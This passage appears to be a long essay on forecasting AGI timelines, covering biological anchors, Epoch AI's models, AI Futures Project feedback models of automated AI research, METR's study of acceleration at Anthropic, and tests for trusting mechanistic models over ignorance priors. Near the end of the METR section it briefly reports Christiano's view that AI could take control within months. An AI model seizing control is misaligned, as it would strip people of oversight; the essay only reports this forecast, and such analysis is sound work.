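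In the dialogue, Yudkowsky replied that even an upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive approach would work. He suspected that it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

Karnofsky was right on this point. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that progress had remained smooth and measurable, and that no change of method had been large enough to overturn the framework. It held that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 had changed the trend, but was not the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind.

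Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date. He had argued that AGI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would use the extra decades to find something better. Deep learning now seems to be succeeding quickly. The upper limit also held in the sense Karnofsky intended, since a median of 2052 is compatible with AGI in 2030, but it was too loose to be much help to anyone making plans in 2020.

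### How much depends on one input

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that although Cotra's report has hundreds of pages and many inputs, its conclusion seemed to follow from one assumption, that the price of compute would keep falling as it had under Moore's law. If the price falls for long enough, developers can afford any amount of compute, even the amount needed to repeat evolution.

This point was fair for the later part of the century, but it matters little for near dates. By Epoch AI's lower estimate, hardware became about 1.35 times more cost-effective each year. If that improvement had stopped in 2020, effective compute would have grown 7.9-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and covering twelve orders of magnitude would take 13 years instead of 12.

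In passing, nostalgebraist added that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image recognition. That input mattered far more. Correcting it alone raises the growth rate from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year and cuts the wait from 22 years to 13.

Hobbhahn, who had criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges, also reran the model with different inputs. An update to his post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but his result shows that the model could produce a much earlier date before the post-ChatGPT surge in investment had ended.

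Cotra tried to guard against this kind of dependence by publishing a spreadsheet that let readers change her assumptions, but the spreadsheet could not show which assumption was likely to be wrong, or by how much.

### Epoch AI's later models

Epoch AI has since built two models that do not take their structure from biology. The Direct Approach, from 2023, relies on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training compute grows. The smaller the errors, the more text an ideal judge must read to tell the language model's writing from a person's. If the judge could not tell its scientific papers from those of scientists, the language model could presumably do the research behind them. The compute needed to train it is an upper limit on what AI needs to do research, because AI might be able to do research without imitating scientists so closely.

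The length of text that passes is inversely proportional to the model's avoidable error per word. If that error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, passing with text ten times as long requires 10^(1/0.15), or about 5 million, times as much compute. Reaching that takes six and a half years if compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the standard is a short paper or a book, which the scaling law does not determine.

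The other inputs resemble Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists the cost of the largest reasonable training run in 2023, the yearly growth in spending, and algorithmic progress. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which does not aim to improve text prediction, so a scaling law for text prediction misses the progress that comes from it.

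GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a compute requirement with a model of the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks and output rises, which pays for more chips and research. GATE therefore calculates spending, which Cotra had to forecast separately, but doing so requires assumptions about how well investors foresee the gains from automation. Users must still supply an estimate of how much compute AI needs before it can do every task.

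## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

The growth rates in most compute-based forecasts come from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI does a growing share of that work, progress should speed up, and a forecast with fixed growth rates will put the milestone too late. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE include this speedup, and the AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around it.

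*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to a company's effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

### What decides between acceleration and fading

A slightly more general form of the economic model behind Davidson's researcher-year trials makes the feedback precise. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *S* is then

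*c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. λ describes how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

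Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 19 months |
| The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 times | 13 years |

The data do not yet show which row is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the most detailed study of the question, by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, found that the returns to software research may be high enough for acceleration but did not settle the matter.

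### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses the same formulas throughout, but its builders divide the results into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then calculates when a company will have that much. Slower growth in chips, investment and hiring delays this date, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

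An automated coder can run experiments quickly but may not know which ones are worth running. The second stage is therefore about research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research.

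In the third stage, people no longer contribute and AI improves itself. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others, the feedback fades until the company gets more chips. The outcome depends mostly on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the comparison between λ and β. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, so the feedback would fade. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter.

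Nobody had measured research taste directly, so the model's builders estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Kokotajlo therefore trusted the model's date for automated coding more than its predictions of how fast the later stages would go.

### The bottleneck objection

Erdil and other critics doubt that software alone can drive this process, because research requires experiments, which need chips. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of a project waiting for experiments to run. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would go four times as fast, and even smarter AI would not speed it up further unless it also cut the waiting.

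Defenders of the feedback argument reply that about half of the recent growth in effective compute came from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. This reply is weak because researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing rapidly. Companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data what either would have achieved alone.

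A better reply is that good researchers need fewer experiments. This is why the AI Futures Model gives research taste a large role. Someone who picks the right experiment the first time saves the computing power that a colleague would use on nine failed ones. It is unknown how far better judgement can reduce the need for experiments, since even excellent researchers can't predict everything that an experiment would show.

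The model also accounts for part of the objection by counting compute for experiments as an input, so faster coding helps less and less as that compute runs short. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added another delay, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from most improvements in software. This change made very fast progress in the third stage less likely.

### Errors in the earlier model

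The model behind *AI 2027* treated these limits much more crudely. In 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, showed that a graph its authors had circulated did not represent the model's typical trajectory. The authors agreed and awarded titotal $500. They also withdrew one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons.

Assuming such growth strongly affects the forecast, because the date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends on the first doubling time and on how quickly the doublings shorten, but not on how long the horizon is today.

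When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the graph.

The authors found larger errors themselves. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than an automated coder, was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

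| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute | 1 year later |

Part of the two-year change came from a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The old model also left out diminishing returns, by oversight. It implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which amounts to setting β to zero.

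### Three ways to anchor an automated coder

Even with the feedback modelled properly, the forecast needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. By August 2026 the model could produce this estimate by extrapolating time horizons (as before), the leading AI company's revenue, or coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

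An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus 1. If uplift is now *u*, the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, and automated coding corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. With these estimates, the threshold is reached in 21 months, in May 2028. If uplift was actually 1.2 in August 2026, the date moves to May 2029. If it was 4, the date moves to September 2027.

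Lifland and colleagues preferred this method because the threshold is much less uncertain. Kokotajlo had wondered whether an automated coder needed a time horizon of one month or a hundred years, but his threshold for uplift was 20 and the full model's was 32, a difference of less than a factor of two. They also expected growth in uplift to be closer to exponential than growth in time horizons, which would make the forecast depend less on the shape of the curve.

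Uplift is hard to measure, which is a drawback of these models. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. A later study pointed to an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) considered it only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved, partly because of who chose to take part. Developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join a study in which they might have to work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to record.

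Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. Their answers rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which would mean the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project forecasters thought the staff probably overestimated their uplift, but noted that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. But the bias was probably not constant, because the lower figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the higher figure was a geometric mean from a different survey. METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey for reasons including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

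Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied an uplift of more than 2x for researchers under every standard economic model he tried. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

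Revenue is the easiest of the three to measure, and it grew tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But it also depends on prices and on how much compute companies set aside for customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total could accelerate simply because Anthropic's share was rising.

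All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

### From December 2025 to August 2026

Lifland's version of the December model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was late 2029, thought a slowdown was more likely than not in the next year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate.

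By April 2026 there had been no slowdown. METR had revised its measurements and new models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also cited the popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

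| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Corrected model of AI's help with research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added, and better grades for *AI 2027* |

In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed far more about the late end of their forecasts than the early end. Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

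In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario against events and found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

To turn a grade into a forecast, they divided the scenario's time until takeoff by the grade. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its AI takes off from the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 75% it would begin after 28 months, in mid-2027. The method assumes that reality will follow the same path at a different speed. The overall grade also depends on how it is calculated, since averaging over individual predictions instead of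 categories gave 75% even in February.

One critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's contribution to research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction.

### METR's study of Anthropic

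In November 2026 METR published a direct investigation of that contribution. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one. The scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

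Unreleased models account for part of the result. Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Either way, a forecast for the whole industry should not simply adopt Anthropic's figure.

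METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The interviews suggest how AI might have such an effect. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, one researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and start running, and that with AI's help he was willing to try more of them. Others gave AI agents as many as ten ideas at once to implement and test.

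Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The rise in test scores is public, but the evidence on training compute is missing and the evidence for the 80% figure is incomplete. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

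### How the study implies a pace of 1.7

A pace of 1.9 times the historical rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

| Measured pace | Basis | Pace due to AI if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI if its share is 50% |
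|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | All developers | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast would still be about right if the figure for all developers is the better guide.

A pace of 1.7 requires employees to be much more than 1.7 times as productive. If half of all progress comes from adding chips, which AI does not yet speed up, software must improve 2.4 times as fast as before to raise the overall pace to 1.7. Software research itself depends partly on chips, so researchers must have become more than 2.4 times as productive. This makes the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April seem more plausible.

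The result also bears on the bottleneck objection. If AI really has raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.7, shortages of compute for experiments have not cancelled out its help so far. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Compute shortages could still stop the acceleration later. In the earlier example, where waiting takes a quarter of the time, the overall speedup cannot exceed a factor of four.

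### The November forecast and its critics

Lifland and colleagues had not expected a figure near 1.7 so soon. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a pace by November. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that pace around April 2027, so the actual figure was now about five months ahead of the scenario, after lagging far behind it in February. Part of that change reflects how uncertain the earlier estimates of AI's contribution were.

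The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's result. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept. They compared this method with several simpler ones.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
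|---|---|
| Model filtered to match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The simpler methods support the forecast without using the full feedback model, and three of the four dates would hold even if AI's help grew no stronger than the trends imply. But much of the data for these methods comes from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

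Filtering also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose that in August someone saw a 4% chance that the true pace was at least 1.7, and thought METR's result was five times as likely if the pace was that high as if it was lower. The result should have raised that probability only to about 17%. The forecasters moved further because they concluded that the model had been wrong. They proposed several explanations but could not establish which was right.

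Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought the group had gone slightly too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He argued that past measurements are noisy and that small errors in the rate of acceleration become large errors in the date. He also asked why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

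Other sceptics suspect that the jump came from an unusually large model. If so, progress should slow again once the benefit of the extra size is used up. METR's finding on training compute counts against this, but the evidence for it is redacted. Epoch AI found a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for ordinary ones, which suggests that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, so they cannot easily explain a change in October 2025.

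METR was more confident about the direction of the change than about its size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. Cotra, now at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

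Some outside observers also changed their minds. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano thinks progress could become fast enough for AI to take control within six to twelve months.

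## Tests for letting a mechanism override an ignorance prior

At the end of 2026, Laplace's rule gives AGI a median date of 2097, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. Anyone making plans needs to decide how far knowledge of the causes should displace the count of failures. Davidson thought a prior like his was of little use for goals with measurable progress or clear precursors. For example, nobody needs a prior to know that a large civilisation on Mars won't appear next year, because people would see the preparations long before. He added that the more confidence people have in arguments about how someone might build AGI, the less they should rely on his numbers.

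There is no agreed list of tests for this. The six below are a new combination of arguments that several writers have made for other purposes, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The symmetry, stability and explanatory order tests check the prior. Measured links and interim success check the model, and changed conditions checks whether past failures are still relevant. A forecast passes a test when the result is a reason to prefer the mechanism to the prior.

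### Symmetry

In Jaynes's example of a shuffled deck, equal probabilities are justified because swapping two cards changes nothing the forecaster knows. The forecaster knows a great deal that distinguishes 1960 from 2027, so those years don't meet this standard.

Background knowledge can break the symmetry even when the record seems to be the only evidence. Davidson imagines someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month. Laplace's rule supports that guess, but the guesser also knows that most buildings last far longer. After his research, Davidson distrusted priors that appeal because of their symmetry, simplicity or maximum entropy, and preferred to base a prior on reference classes.

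Applied strictly, this test would rule out nearly every ignorance prior, since few possibilities are as interchangeable as shuffled cards. An asymmetry should count only if the forecaster can tell which possibility it favours and roughly by how much. For AI the direction is clear, because AGI is more likely to arrive in a year with more researchers and better computers. The size of the difference is much harder to estimate.

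### Stability

A forecast based on what somebody knows shouldn't change much when they describe the same knowledge in different units. Laplace's rule fails this test badly, as Ada and Byron found when they counted quiet decades and quiet years. Davidson's prior changes little when the unit switches from years to months, but switching from years to compute almost quadruples his central forecast for 2036.

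The gap has since widened. At the end of 2026, his central inputs give AGI a 0.3% chance in the next year if we count years, and 0.5% if we count research and assume it grows by 11% a year. We could instead give each order of magnitude of effective compute between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations a 4% chance of being the one that suffices. John Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective operations. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7-fold a year, developers have now passed 10²⁹, and the chance for the next year is about 6%, more than twenty times the figure from counting years.

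Davidson described another instability when a forecaster knows roughly where the search must end. Suppose AGI needs at least 10²⁰ operations, and a forecaster is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is a trial and there is one virtual success, AGI is 57% likely by 10²³ operations. If the forecaster becomes 95% sure of the upper limit, the figure rises to 74%. This happens because the distribution has a long tail, so making AGI unlikely to need more than 10⁴⁰ operations requires putting most of the probability near the start. Spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude gives about 14% in both cases, and Davidson recommends this kind of distribution for anyone who knows an end-point.

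Mechanistic models can be unstable too. The growth rate of time horizons depends on the trend's starting year, and the chance of early arrival in Cotra's model depends on how we group the anchors. A change of unit can also be an improvement. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) advised forecasters to change units deliberately. Development projects in different technologies, for example, are easier to compare by percentage over budget than by cost. When two units give different answers, one may contain more information. If so, the forecaster should switch to it before giving up on priors.

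### Explanatory order

Huemer advises being indifferent about causes, which here means putting the prior on whatever determines the date of AGI instead of on the date itself. Cotra's model works this way. Its main uncertainty is about how much compute is enough, and the date then follows from how fast compute grows. We can check whether a quantity is a cause by imagining that it alone changes. Calendar time is not a cause, because a year in which nobody did any research would bring AGI no closer.

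The importance of computing power to AI progress depends on the period. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes how little researchers could once do with more of it. When Moravec was writing in 1988, chess programs searched through possible moves and had no long training phase, and researchers could train neural networks only a few layers deep. In 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine-learning contest, averaged the results of 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single, much larger one. A thousand times more hardware would therefore have helped researchers much less in 1988 than in 2020, when larger networks trained on more data reliably performed better.

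A forecaster can pass this test and still choose the wrong cause. Yudkowsky accused Moravec of looking for his keys under the streetlight, because Moravec had a good graph of computing power but none of how much people knew about building minds. Spreading probability evenly over values of the wrong cause is no better than spreading it over years, and the mistake is harder to notice because the calculation is longer.

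### Measured links

In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky offers a half-serious law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate a date from it without knowing today's minimum. One poorly known factor can spoil an AGI forecast in the same way.

Suppose someone knows the supply of compute to within a factor of 2 and the amount AI requires to within a factor of 100,000. In orders of magnitude, the errors are 0.3 and 5. If they are independent, the combined error is √(0.3² + 5²), or 5.01. Measuring the supply perfectly would reduce it only to 5.00. Moravec spent several chapters supporting what was already the strongest part of his forecast, the claim that chips would keep improving.

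A bad guess shifts the forecast date less when the supply is growing quickly. An error of five orders of magnitude shifts it by 17 years if supply grows a thousandfold per decade, roughly the pace in Moravec's time. The shift is 13 years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in Cotra's inputs, and 5 years at 10.7-fold. It therefore makes more sense to work out how many years an error in each guess would shift the date than to require that everything be measured. A model can pass with one poorly known factor if the date hardly depends on it.

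Forecasters can also mistake a guess for a measurement, as Cotra did with algorithmic progress. Her comparison of brains with AI models assumed that human designs lag behind natural ones by a similar margin in different fields, an assumption supported mainly by an eight-page document. Repeating the comparison with the machines of 1950 and 2000 would have been a better test.

### Interim success

Successful predictions are a reason to trust a model if rival models did not make them too. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of being right, the model gives some outcome a probability of 80%, and the outcome then occurs. The model's chance of being right rises to only 22% if the alternatives gave the outcome a probability of 70%, but to 67% if they gave it 10%.

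The successful prediction also has to involve the part of the model that determines the date. Moravec's hardware forecast was off by only two years after two decades. But according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he also assumed that engineers with brain-scale hardware would soon match the brain's abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the agility and vision of spiders better than they did.

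Fitting a model to the past is weaker evidence than predicting correctly in advance, because the forecaster already knows the answers. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits past progress very well. Eliezer replies that someone looking back can choose, from a thousand possible trends, the one that happened to continue. If the model is vague, its builder can also decide afterwards which cases it covered.

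Dated predictions with stated probabilities are much harder to adjust in this way. The AI Futures Project's August model failed such a test in November, when METR's result showed a pace of progress that the model had given less than a 4% chance. But this failure does little to support the ignorance prior, because progress was faster than the model predicted.

Nobody has tested the prior much either. Davidson's prior correctly assigned a low probability to AGI before the end of 2026, but so did Cotra's model. As future research, Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well his method would have forecast them.

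If we wait for interim success, a model may not have a good record until its forecast is almost due. According to Yudkowsky, people were saying that the first nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane flight were fifty years away when each was two years away. Someone who had demanded a proven model of either would have had almost no warning.

### Changed conditions

Past failures are evidence about future attempts only if the attempts are alike. Davidson showed how much this matters for Laplace's rule by changing the date from which failures count. As of the end of 2020, the rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count starts in 1800, 20% if it starts in 1956, and 43% if it starts in 2000.

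The growth of effective compute is one measure of how much conditions have changed. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the latest year accounts for 91% of all the effective compute ever used, although it is only one of seventy years of research. Davidson mentioned another change, the growth in the number of AI researchers. This growth probably happened partly because earlier research went well, which makes it evidence of progress, but in his prior it counts only as more attempts.

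However, discounting old failures does not always raise the forecast this much. A start date of 2000 more than doubles the forecast from Laplace's rule, but it raises Davidson's central forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. His prior is low mostly because other ambitious projects have progressed slowly. To set that evidence aside, a forecaster must show that AI research in 2026 differs from those projects, which is harder than showing that it differs from AI research in 1960.

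A mechanistic model can also fail when conditions change. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep improving on the same schedule for decades after computers matched the brain. Yudkowsky objected around 2004 that the schedule depends on the speed of human thought, so it would be unlikely to hold once AI researchers could think thousands of times faster. Feedback models are an answer to this objection, but their builders estimated many of the constants from years when people did most of the research.

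### Three forecasts compared

The table applies each test using what people knew when they made the forecast.

| Test | Moravec, 1988 | Biological anchors, 2020 | Feedback models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Passes: computers were improving about a thousandfold per decade | Passes: chips and spending were improving or growing | Passes: AI also helps with AI research |
| Stability | Passes: counting researchers roughly doubles the prior's yearly chance | Passes: counting compute almost quadruples the prior's forecast for 2036 | Passes: counting effective compute multiplies the yearly chance by more than twenty |
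| Explanatory order | Fails: AI methods could make little use of extra computing power | Passes: larger models performed better | Partly passes: compute and research effort both matter, but nobody knows how far one can replace the other |
| Measured links | Fails: nobody could measure progress in knowledge of how to build AI | Fails: the compute requirement was a guess and the data on algorithms were poor | Partly passes: data exist on test scores and revenue, but research taste is an inference |
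| Interim success | Fails: the link from hardware to ability had no successes | Fails: the model was new | Partly passes: AI has sped up research, but by more than the models allowed |
| Changed conditions | Passes: no computer yet matched Moravec's estimate for the brain | Passes: no training run had come near most of the anchors | Passes: recent systems used most of the effective compute in history |

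All three forecasts pass the symmetry, stability and changed-conditions tests, so those tests alone would have supported Moravec's model in 1988 as strongly as they support the newest ones. They can reveal weaknesses in the prior, but they don't show that any particular model is good. Measured links and interim success are therefore the most useful tests for telling a good mechanism from a poor one. Only the feedback models pass either of these even in part, and much of the evidence for that comes from one company, which redacted many of the details.

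A model that fails a test can still be a better guide than the prior. Someone who rejected Cotra's biological anchors model because it relied on guesses, and used Davidson's prior instead, would have had a median AGI date after 2100. If AGI arrives around when most forecasters now expect, Cotra's median of 2052 will have been closer by about half a century. The measured-links test would still have been worth applying in 2020, because it would have drawn attention to Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress.

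### The outside view

The strongest case for keeping the prior comes from research on how people plan. Kahneman and Tversky described an "internal approach", in which people forecast a project by thinking through its parts, and an "external approach", in which they look at how similar projects turned out. These are now usually called the inside view and the outside view. The internal approach tends to produce the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after similar projects have run late.

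One reason is that small risks add up. A building can be late because of a strike, bad weather or a missing delivery, each unlikely. If there are twenty such problems, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. Planners who allow extra time for delays usually allow too little, because they start from the original estimate and adjust it. The external approach doesn't require a list of problems, and it accounts for ones nobody has thought of, since such problems also delayed the earlier projects.

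Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overoptimistic forecasts on people's tendency to treat each problem as unique and base their predictions on plans. Kahneman had made this mistake himself in 1976, while helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team, including a curriculum expert, forecast the completion date from their own plans. When someone then asked the expert how similar teams had fared, his answer implied a much gloomier forecast, which turned out to be right. Kahneman later wrote in *McKinsey Quarterly* that its spectacular accuracy was "surely a fluke" and no evidence for the outside view, the method of forecasting from similar cases. He defended the method because, with a well-chosen reference class, it gives a rough idea of where the answer lies and may show that the inside view, a forecast based on plans, isn't even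 close.

Experiments provide better evidence. In Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002), people asked to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts less accurate. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reports that prompting people to think about comparable cases lowered their average forecast of their own performance by 20%, even though people without the prompt knew the same facts.

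The inside view had more mixed results in a much larger test. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Forecasters who took the inside view tended to be less accurate. An older automated measure of how much forecasters used comparison classes correlated at 0.28 with their accuracy.

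But the researchers defined the inside view as considering only the current question and ignoring precedent. They treated causal reasoning as a separate pattern, which appeared in 77% of the explanations, while statistical reasoning appeared in only 19%. Causal reasoning had a small negative weight in the formula that best predicted accuracy, but no analytical pattern was negatively correlated with accuracy on its own. To the researchers' surprise, forecasters who complained that a question was too complex to answer accurately did slightly better than others.

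These results support checking a causal model against precedents, but not discarding the model. They are only indirect evidence about AGI, because the tournament's questions stayed open for weeks or months.

### How far the outside view applies to AGI

Kahneman and Tversky themselves made an exception for problems with few relevant precedents, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that on such questions the expert must rely entirely on information about the case. A forecast of AGI looks more like the leukaemia question than like a building project. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) strongly favours the outside view for most projects but accepts that this view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

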